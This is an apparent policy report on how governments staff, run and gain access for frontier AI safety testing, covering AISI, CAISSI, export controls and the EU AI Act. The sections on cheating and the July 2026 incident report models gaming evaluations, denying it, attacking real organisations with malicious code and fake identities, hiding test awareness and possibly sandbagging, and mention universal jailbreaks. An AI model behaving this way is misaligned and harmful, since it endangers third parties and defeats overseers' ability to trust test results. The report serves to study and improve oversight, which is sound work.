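| Find a person | Advertise the job and interview for weeks | The reserve list gives four names within an hour |
| Check for conflicts | Collect financial forms, then review them | Compare forms already on file with the companies involved |
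| Appoint | Negotiate pay and terms | Activate a contract signed last year |
| Clear for secret information | Investigate for months | Confirm that the clearance is still valid |
| Begin work | Some time next spring | Tuesday morning, with a laptop and a briefing |

The checks are much the same in both columns, but the reserve does most of them before the crisis. The main exception is the check for conflicts of interest, which has to wait because nobody knows in advance which company's model will be involved.

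That check could remove the most useful people. Suppose two of the four experts on the list work for the company that probably made the model. The agency cannot let them direct an investigation of their own employer, though it could still question them about how the model works. If the third owns shares in a competitor, only a university researcher is left to lead the investigation. A reserve therefore needs several people with each skill, drawn from different employers.

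Even with the paperwork done, the experts a government urgently needs may be unavailable, because their employers will want them too and may be dealing with the same attack. A reserve of 200 company engineers would supply only 100 if half were busy protecting their employers' systems. Governments and employers should agree in advance, by contract, who has first call on an engineer's time. Governments should also rely more on academics, retired staff and non-profits than they would if they chose people by skill alone.

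The legal limit of 130 days a year is less of a problem, because it allows 26 five-day weeks, enough for a six-month emergency. Mahmood's part-time reserve could also help with the surge, since experts who already spent a few weeks each year at the cyber agency would know its staff and systems when the alert came. Mahmood suggests $100 million for a version at the Pentagon, to cover pay and clearances.

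A surge of outside experts still depends on permanent staff, who must recognise that the problem involves AI, ask the experts the right questions and pass the answers to people who can act on them. With a few dozen people, CAISSI would struggle to do this for several crises at once.

### Governments without frontier companies

Most governments cannot copy AISI, and few have tried to. The European Commission's AI Office opened in 2024 and had more than 125 staff by 2025, many of them working on law and policy. It can also consult a panel of up to 60 independent experts for scientific advice. This arrangement suits a body that enforces rules across the European Union, but part-time advisers cannot replace a laboratory that tests every important model.

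In Asia and Australia, governments have mostly built on existing institutions. Japan put its institute inside a technology agency in 2024, with a few dozen staff at first. Singapore gave the job to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University that already had S$50 million in funding. India announced a network in 2025 in which universities and other partners do much of the research. This means the government doesn't have to recruit scientists into the civil service, but it also makes it harder to direct everybody to one urgent problem. Australia set aside A$29.9 million for an institute that it planned to open in early 2026.

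China has frontier AI companies and has spread the work of building scientific capacity among several organisations. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025, brings together universities, state research bodies and laboratories, and the city of Beijing has its own institute. This arrangement gives the state access to many scientists, but outsiders cannot easily tell who advises the leadership or how candid the advice is.

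*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a wider comparison co-led by a head of that Beijing institute, uses public information to assess how well 24 countries had prepared. Most did relatively well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. At most seven of the 24 (fewer than 30%) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

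The study's findings are consistent with the difficulty of hiring. A government can open an institute by announcing it and appointing a director, but it needs specialists to test models, and they are scarce. The study could not count secret government work, so it may underrate some security agencies. Its contributors include Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, which have an interest in how people judge AI governance.

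Smaller countries can save effort by using shared tools. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it, including the American one. A team of ten in Nairobi, for example, can write questions in Swahili instead of building its own evaluation software. It can also run the same test as a team in London and compare the answers.

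Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, formed an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Its members include Britain, Canada, Kenya, South Korea and the United States. They have run joint tests in several languages. A safeguard that works in English may fail in another language, and no single institute employs testers who speak all of those languages.

Governments also pool knowledge through the International AI Safety Report, which is backed by some 30 countries. About 100 experts, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, review published research on AI's abilities and risks. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. A minister in a country with no AI scientists can read it and learn where researchers agree. However, AI advances so quickly that an annual review is soon out of date, and the minister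 cannot use it to judge whether a model released last week is dangerous.

The network also does not give every member access to unreleased models. Companies share those models with the British and American testers under separate agreements, and neither government can freely pass on secret information. Problems at the larger members also affect the smaller ones. If AISI lost early access again, as it did for 17 days in autumn 2026, a country that relied on its warnings would also learn of dangers later.

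Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain should do more of this international research, because it is not one of the two AI superpowers and can act as an honest broker. But they warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff, and cite research funding as an example of work it should avoid. AISI already funds some research through its Alignment Project, which has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 research teams. Grants let AISI benefit from scientists it could never hire, though its own scientists must spend time choosing and supervising the projects.

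### Skill and capture

The obvious place for governments to recruit people who understand frontier models is the companies that build them. Critics worry that hiring from these companies leads to capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to examine. A tester who hopes to join an AI company next year may soften a damning report. Others may soften their reports without any thought of personal gain. A tester who spent five years at a company that releases a model every few months may assume that the next model will be released and ask only how to make it a little safer.

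Refusing to hire such people would be worse. They know which tests a company found embarrassing, how a model can be trained to score well on a test, and which questions a company would rather not answer. A team without that knowledge would have to rely more on what the companies told it, and could end up serving their interests despite having no ties to them.

Governments can limit conflicts of interest without banning the people who have them. Making recruits sell their shares deals with one motive, though it makes recruitment harder, as Mahmood describes. Restricting the jobs they can take afterwards deals with another. On 17 November the Civil Service Commission published a review of Britain's rules on the jobs that senior officials and political advisers take after they leave government. A long waiting period may be reasonable for a director, but a year's ban on working for AI companies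 would keep a 28-year-old engineer out of much of the field, and many such engineers would decline the job.

A better rule for ordinary testers would keep them from testing models made by their last employer or by a company they are discussing a job with. A team of 100 could easily follow this rule, but in a team of 28, the only person who understands a certain kind of biological test may have just left the company whose model needs testing. Small budgets therefore make a testing unit less independent as well as less capable.

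Some conflicts of interest involve the whole government. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their AI models, on top of £100 million from the Treasury. The lab is separate from AISI, and the credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value. But if AISI found a serious flaw in one of those companies' models, ministers would have to confront a firm that was helping to supply the government's own lab.

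There is little direct evidence that industry has captured AISI. In November it wrote to Burnham that current safety methods had significant limitations, an assessment unflattering to the industry. But Amodei and many company employees had been saying much the same for months, so AISI did not have to contradict them. A published finding that a company disputed would be a stronger test of its independence.

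Publication is also the best protection against lenient testing, because outside scientists can then look for signs of it. This works regardless of the testers' previous jobs. But it cannot help if a company declines to provide the model, and a testing unit that depends on voluntary access has a reason to stay on good terms with companies even if none of its staff has worked for one.

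## What government tests of AI models can and cannot show

To test an AI model, government scientists must turn a broad worry, such as whether AI could help criminals cripple a hospital, into something they can measure. By December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had tested more than 30 frontier models in fields such as hacking, chemistry and biology.

### How testers measure hacking ability

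Testers begin by choosing a hazard and describing it precisely. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* advises them to name the harmful outcome, the people who might cause it, the tools those people already have, and the obstacle the model would remove. For example, testers could ask whether a small gang with no specialist could use the model to take over a company's network, because "Could AI help hackers?" is too vague to test. The gang's lack of a specialist matters because a gang that already had one would gain less from the model.

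The testers then turn the hazard into tasks. Because they cannot attack a real company, AISI builds practice targets. In the shorter tasks, the model must break into a small simulated system and find a hidden string of letters and numbers, called a flag, which a computer can check. AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has 32 steps.

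A score of 60% means little without knowing how hard the tasks are, so testers compare the model with people. AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need, from none to at least ten years. It also estimates how long each task would take an expert, so it can calculate time horizons like METR's. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, as of May 2026 the institute had timed people on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It had only a few timings for the six longest tasks, which matter most for judging the newest models.

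Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. A model that fails with basic instructions may succeed with better tools or more attempts. In one experiment for the Trends Report, AISI staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions they gave to a leading model. Its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, although the model had not changed. It also needed only about 13% as many tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, to reach a 25% success rate.

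Full elicitation makes it harder to compare models over time. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per short task to compare new models fairly with old ones, and it acknowledges that this understates what the newest models can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, but thinks a higher limit would probably improve the results there too. A well-funded attacker would have no reason to stop at either limit. Capped scores are therefore useful for tracking trends, but a minister who wants to know the worst a model could do needs an uncapped score.

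AISI usually measures a model's hacking ability with the company's safety filters switched off, and tests the safeguards separately. Its experts pose as attackers and look for a jailbreak, a way to make the model answer requests it should refuse. By December 2025 they had found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request, for every system they had tested. Finding one for biological misuse took 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often weaker, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply remove its safeguards.

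Finally, the testers report the result and the conditions that produced it. For example, AISI put the 80% time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes of an expert's work, but added that this estimate holds only under its usual token limit and for tasks that resemble its own. AISI normally runs each task ten times per model and publishes a standard error, which shows roughly how much the average score might change with other tasks of the same kind. The standard error does not measure how well such tasks represent real attacks.

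### What AISI has found

The Trends Report gives a baseline for AI's abilities at the end of 2025.

| Test | Early result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% success (late 2023) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself to other computers | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |
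| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below PhD-level experts (2022) | Up to 60% above them |

On the biology test, the experts scored only 38%, so a score 60% higher is about 61%, well short of perfect. On the self-copying tasks, models did best at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to keep a copy running on a new machine.

The cyber figures were soon out of date. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. It was also the first model to finish The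 Last Ones, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours, and it did so in three of ten attempts.

A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, a gap that large would appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time even if the two versions were equally good. The later version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had finished, and this is better evidence of improvement. A government that tests one version of a model therefore cannot assume that the result holds for the next version, even if the company keeps the same name.

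Both ranges imitate small networks with nobody defending them, and the model starts with a foothold inside. The results are strong evidence that the model could take over the network of a poorly protected small business. They are much weaker evidence that it could do the same to a bank whose security team watches for intruders and locks them out. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges.

AISI also needs harder tasks, because Mythos Preview completed the six longest ones every time, even with the token limit. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. METR had the same problem with its original tasks.

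Testers can also estimate how long defenders have before an ability spreads. In July 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models could hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

### Measuring uplift

A model can answer many biology questions correctly without being much help to a beginner, who may ask the wrong questions or misunderstand the answers. Testers therefore also measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with a model than without it. They divide people at random into two groups, let only one group use the model, and compare the results.

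AISI asked non-experts to write a laboratory plan for producing a virus, a task that normally requires training. Some could use frontier models, and the others had only the internet. AISI scores such plans on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means something essential is missing. It has also tested a selection of such plans in a laboratory. The odds of writing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high in the group with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

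The 4.7 figure compares odds, the ratio of successes to failures, so it does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. Suppose that 20% of the internet group wrote a workable plan, which is odds of one to four. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of 54% with AI. If only 2% of the internet group had succeeded, the rate with AI would be about 9%. Both results would be worrying, but a government would prepare differently if half of all amateurs could write such a plan than if fewer than a tenth could.

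*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports similar results. Scale Labs, part of the American company Scale AI, worked on the study with the biosecurity group SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) on tasks that took up to 13 hours. On three of four tests, they also beat experts who had only the internet. Nearly 90% of participants said that safeguards had not made it much harder to get potentially dangerous information.

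Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. A future chatbot that gave clearer explanations could help novices more, even with the same knowledge of biology. Testers should therefore repeat such studies when companies change how people interact with a model, as well as when its test scores rise.

"In silico" means that the participants did all the work on a computer. Growing a real virus also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. AISI's own laboratory studies found that novices could succeed at hard practical tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed, though they may also have been more determined to begin with. Success in the laboratory is more worrying than a good written plan, but AISI had published few details of these studies by the end of 2025.

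### Why governments want private questions

If a test's questions and answers are on the internet, a company may train a model on them, even by accident. A high score may then show only that the model was trained on the test. Governments therefore want questions that no company has seen.

In October 2026 Scale published the results of DualChem, a chemistry test it had built with CAISSI. The test has 600 questions, which experts chose and PhD-level evaluators reviewed. The questions are "dual-use", meaning the same knowledge could help somebody make a medicine or a poison. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

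Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models. A typical model answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). On 600 questions, that is about 300 correct answers for a typical model and 400 for the best. The extra hundred answers might all concern harmless steps, so the best model isn't necessarily a third more dangerous.

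A more troubling finding was that the models' refusals did not match the balance of risk and benefit in the questions. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse questions with high risk and little benefit, and to answer those with low risk and high benefit. Even when a model identified a question as dual-use, it usually answered. Answering is often the right decision, because most people who ask how to make a protein have a good reason. A model that refused everything would look safe but be useless to chemists, so testers need to judge which questions a model refuses as well as how many.

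If a government keeps its test questions secret, outside scientists cannot check whether the questions are sensible or the official answers are correct. A government can reduce this problem by publishing a few retired questions and letting independent experts inspect the rest in confidence. The developer may also see the secret questions if testers have to send them to a model on the developer's computers.

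In July NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform that deals with some of these problems. It tests models on contributed data in a closed environment. An organisation with suitable data contributes it with a task and learns how well leading models perform. For instance, a fire service might supply photographs of burning buildings and ask models to spot the exits. A developer submits a model and learns how it compares with others, without seeing the data.

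The platform is still small. It opened with results from one model and three image-analysis tests, which cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. In a road map, NIST (2026) envisages hundreds of tests, some using sensitive but unclassified government data. NIST will publish each model's name and score, with a measure of uncertainty.

So far AITE is more useful for deciding whether to adopt AI than for judging whether a model is dangerous. It could help a fire service choose a model, but participation is voluntary, and none of its first tests measures the ability to hack or make weapons. Still, it lets government scientists publish comparable results without revealing the questions.

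### Models that cheat

Keeping test questions private does not stop a model from cheating during the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that the task forbids or was never meant to allow. The term does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. Some models searched the internet for the solution, and others attacked the computer running the test instead of the practice target.

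Every model in the study tried to cheat in some runs. AISI tested five models in 475 runs each, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, or about 67, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found these attempts with an automatic monitor that misses some, so the true rates may be higher. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, which suggests that how a company trains a model matters more than how capable it is.

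Models that cheated on tests did not reliably admit it when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The cheating was often missing from their written reasoning too. AISI's staff therefore read the records of test runs before publishing a score, and they believe that no undetected cheating has inflated their published results. Reading the records takes time, which is scarce when companies release models every few weeks. CAISI, as the American unit was then called, built software to search its old test records for cheating.

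A test score will understate a model's ability if a token limit or weak tools held the model back, and overstate it if the model cheated without being caught. A government that sees only the final score cannot tell which error is larger.

### The August 2026 report on seven models

A test can also endanger people outside the laboratory. In late July 2026, AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. Its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system. They stopped the runs within an hour and discovered that some of the models had been acting against real people and organisations.

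AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the person in charge to accept it, but that person refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it concedes that several attempts failed only narrowly, because someone was alert.

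The models were trying to solve the exercise, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. AISI had switched off the companies' cyber filters and given the models open internet access so that they could download tools. In some runs, a mistake in AISI's instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve without breaking its limits, but models also broke the limits in runs without the mistake.

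Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. Customers should not be expected to see such behaviour at that rate, since they get the model with its filters on and seldom ask it to break into a network. The result shows that the behaviour is possible, which nobody had seen so clearly before. The test therefore revealed a danger that AISI had not set out to measure.

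AISI no longer gives models open internet access by default in its cyber tests, and it is introducing monitors that can block a model's actions during a test. These changes will make testing safer but possibly less realistic, because a real attacker's model would have full internet access. AISI has since looked for the same kind of unauthorised attack in simulations, where it can't harm anyone. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than the company's earlier models did.

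### Models that suspect a test

A model may act differently in a simulation than it would if it thought the victims were real. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers recreated the July exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

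Good behaviour in a test is now weaker evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use, because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's testing before release also suggests that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model may suspect that it is being tested without behaving any better as a result. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that Anthropic has measured this suspicion much more thoroughly than its effect. In 43% of the company's audits of its newer Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge linked signs of suspicion inside the model to something it chose to do. But Anthropic said little about whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

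Models also rarely disclose that they have recognised a test. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that AISI found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly recognised tests 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who counted only these disclosures would miss nearly all the cases in which the model recognised a test.

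A model that recognises a test might also hide an ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has confirmed that models can do this when told to. It searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for cases of models reasoning about sandbagging unprompted and found none. That is reassuring about those models, but a model could sandbag without writing down its reasons.

A model's success on a test is easier to interpret than its failure. If a model takes over a simulated network without cheating, it has that ability, whatever it believed about the exercise. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have given it poor tools, or it may have held back.

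### What 300 clean runs leave open

Even a model that does not detect that it is being tested can pass by luck. Suppose that testers run a model 300 times and it never gives a dangerous answer. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the testers therefore cannot rule out a failure rate just under 1%. That rate would produce about 10,000 dangerous answers in a million uses.

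When a model completes n test runs without a failure, testers find the highest failure rate p consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, p is approximately 3/n.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures that rate would cause in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

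The true failure rate may be far below these limits, or even zero. But a government would need about three million runs without a failure to be confident that a model fails no more than once in a million uses. AISI's usual ten repeats are enough to estimate an average across many tasks, but they can't rule out a rare disaster on any one task.

The calculation also assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of real use, but criminals try one wording after another until something works, and then share it. If one wording in 10,000 defeats the safeguards, a patient attacker with a computer might find it in an afternoon, even if ordinary customers never do. AISI therefore has experts search for jailbreaks as well as counting refusals.

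### Why AISI does not certify models

AISI has said since 2023 that it will not designate any model as "safe", and its later results support that decision. Its tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability or that its safeguards fail, but they cannot show that it has no dangerous abilities, however many tests are run. AISI also warns that it may underestimate a model's full abilities, because it often cannot retrain the model and does not always build special tools for it.

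The tests are still useful for narrower decisions. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI uses its findings in its work with AI companies, security agencies and other countries. A company can fix a jailbreak, or a cyber agency can warn hospitals about a model's new ability, without knowing whether the model is safe in every other respect.

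Some critics want governments to publish more of the results. AISI publishes a lot, but it sensibly withholds details of its most dangerous tasks, and the Trends Report does not name the models behind its charts. The missing names are harder to defend, because a council choosing an AI system cannot tell which one took 10 minutes to jailbreak and which took seven hours. A short public summary could give the exact model version, the date, the number of runs, the token limit and whether the filters were on, without helping an attacker. In August, NIST (2026) asked organisations that run AI evaluations and people who use the reports, including software buyers, to comment on a draft publication.

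Governments could also let outside organisations do more of the testing. Winter and Bullock want the state to support independent testers, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree with three of the *AI 2027* authors that independent auditors should check frontier models. A small unit such as CAISSI could then concentrate on the tests only a government can run. But a company that pays for its own test could choose the most lenient tester, and customers would struggle to tell which reports were careful.

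Accreditation is a possible remedy. An official body would examine the testers, as such bodies already do for laboratories that test drinking water, and only testers that met its standard could issue recognised reports. AISI's experience suggests that a competent tester should put serious effort into elicitation, check the test records for cheating, keep the models under control, and state how many runs it made. It should also have no financial reason to please the developer. Scale, which built DualChem, sells testing services to private companies as well as to the government, so an accreditor would have to ask who those customers were.

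As well as reviewing paperwork, the accreditor could give each applicant a model with a hidden ability and see who finds it. AISI has already run a similar exercise, testing ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance. Keeping the accreditation standard current would be difficult because testing methods change quickly. A standard written in early 2026 might have required open internet access for realism, a practice AISI abandoned that summer. An accreditor would need to revise its standard several times a year and withdraw approval from testers who fell behind. Tests that depend on secret knowledge of weapons would have to stay with the government or with outside scientists who hold security clearances.

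## Whether governments can get access to models and act on what they find

Governments can test only the models they can get access to. In early September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given AISI its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. AISI had more than 100 technical staff and nearly three years of practice, but it had no legal power to make Anthropic provide the model.

Governments have three ways of getting access to a frontier model. In Britain, companies give access voluntarily. In the European Union, officials have had the legal power to demand access since August 2026. A government can also use laws meant for wars, emergencies or trade, as the United States did in June when it applied export controls to Anthropic.

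### The model that Britain did not get

Voluntary access needs no legislation, so it can start within weeks, and it gives the company free expert testing. It had worked well with Anthropic until September, when the company reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote that this was the first time AISI had been absent from pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

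The timing was awkward for ministers because on 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, had asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked whether the government was considering new legal requirements. Days later the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the missing model in the Commons. Andy Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI in reply, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models in future.

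On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior American official as saying this was "because they're American companies". The official added that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared their models with partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that Anthropic had by then declined twice within a month to submit a model to AISI.

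If a model can find flaws in the software that runs American power stations, American officials understandably want to fix them before anyone else uses the model. But AISI would be testing the model, not using it as an ordinary customer, and a second team can catch what the first one misses. In July, AISI discovered Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacking real people and organisations during an exercise.

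On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI would keep its early access after all. The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change, and Narayan partly credited a recent AI summit with King Charles. The interruption had lasted 17 days counting from Britain's confirmation of the White House request, or at least 33 counting from the first reports about Mythos 5.1. Narayan was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement would last. Narayan told Bloomberg that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

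A British law probably would not have prevented this. Parliament can set conditions for selling a product in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to "a set of U.S. organizations", so there was no British sale to regulate. And if an American order forbade what a British law required, a company could obey both only by staying out of Britain. A law would strengthen AISI's position with a reluctant company, but would do much less against the company's own government. Britain's best protection against American restrictions may be that AISI's work is useful to the Americans.

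### Executive Order 14409

The United States has the opposite advantage, since most of the leading companies are under its jurisdiction. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review of new models. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A small group of national security officials builds a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack.
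2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American government communications, decides which models pass the threshold. The order calls these "covered frontier models".
3. Companies that take part give the government a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. They then release it to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure, before anyone else.

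A power company that got the model in step 4 could look for flaws in its own control systems before criminals had a similar tool. The order fills a gap, because American officials had no such process when Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April. But the order is also narrow. Its benchmark measures hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at explaining how to make a nerve agent might not be covered.

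The order does not require companies to take part, and lawyers criticised it within a week for different reasons. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks it creates a framework for proper oversight but does not make that oversight mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that it gives officials broad discretion and avoids both ordinary rulemaking and the courts. Both complaints can be right, and Congress could address them by passing a law that places more duties on companies and more limits on officials.

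It is also unclear what companies get in return for volunteering. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* describes doubts about whether the scheme can work until that is settled. A company that hands over its model may gain goodwill, or at least avoid trouble, but it accepts a delay of up to a month, which is a lot when a rival may release something better in the meantime.

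The details are mostly secret. CBS News reported on 10 September that the administration had finished its testing framework in August but had not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic facts still unknown in mid-October, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. British ministers had a strong interest in the last of these.

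The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. If a company knew the exact tasks, it could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile government could learn which abilities worry American officials most. These reasons don't apply to the procedure, because publishing its deadlines or the name of the official who hears complaints wouldn't help anyone attack infrastructure such as a power station.

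### Export controls and a limited release

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. This showed that the government did not depend on companies' voluntary cooperation. Anthropic could not restore the models until 1 July.

Export controls are laws that require a company to get permission before it supplies sensitive technology to foreigners. According to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites, the government barred Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. American customers could in theory have kept using them, but a company that sells access online cannot easily check the nationality of every user, including foreign engineers working in American offices. This probably explains why Anthropic withdrew the models from everybody.

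The episode shows that a government can remove a frontier model from the market within days, which contradicts the claim that states are always too slow to act. It is unclear whether the action was justified, because the public has not seen the evidence behind it.

This power also depends on the developer being able to switch off access to its model. Anthropic could do so because it runs its models on computers it controls, but a developer cannot once it has published a model's weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help with such models, but only at the right chokepoints. AISI put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so withdrawing a model can give defenders several months at best.

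OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. In July, CNBC reported that officials had begun to decide which companies and organisations could use the newest models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen their own early users through programmes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak. The CNBC story, carried by ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), includes a White House official's denial that the White House approves private companies' releases. That week the White House also launched a clearinghouse for working with companies on cyber weaknesses, which can receive findings about a model's hacking skills.

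### Is this licensing?

Conner calls the American arrangement a de facto licensing system. Under such a system, a company may not act until an official agrees, which came to describe how Anthropic and OpenAI released their best models in 2026. The government asked for the models early, influenced who could use them, and had shown in June what it could do to a company that displeased it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) goes further and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. It compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime", but names neither the models nor the people who described that role.

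The opposing argument is that the scheme is voluntary. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement and sets no penalty for a company that declines to take part. Most AI developers will never build a covered model. When officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, OpenAI agreed, which is how cooperation normally works. Olaizola Rosenblat's criticism also makes sense only if the scheme is not already compulsory.

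Suppose a company finishes a powerful model on 1 March. Under an ordinary licensing law, it would read the published threshold, apply, and wait for a decision by a fixed date. If officials refused, it could appeal to a court. Under the American arrangement, it volunteers the model without knowing where the threshold is. At the end of March, an official might ask it to withhold the model from certain customers. The company could legally refuse, but after the events of 12 June, its lawyers could not tell the board how the government would react.

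"Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description for the few companies with the strongest models, but it is less accurate for everyone else. Those few companies bear much of the burden of a licence without the usual protections of public criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Kapoor and Narayanan feared that voluntary testing would escalate into something like this. It did so within weeks, although the government's power came from an existing export law rather than the testing scheme.

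### Access backed by law

The European Union has written the protections into its AI Act. The Act's duties for companies that supply general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, gained the power to enforce them a year later.

Under Articles 91 to 93 of the act, the office can require a company to supply documents and information. If those are not enough, or if the office wants to investigate a serious risk across Europe, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through the kind of connection that customers' software uses, or access to the source code. The office's panel of scientists can prompt an investigation by sending a formal alert. If the evaluation reveals a serious danger, the Commission can require the company to reduce the danger, restrict the model, or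 withdraw it from the European market.

A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million. A company might still accept a fine that large rather than fall months behind its rivals.

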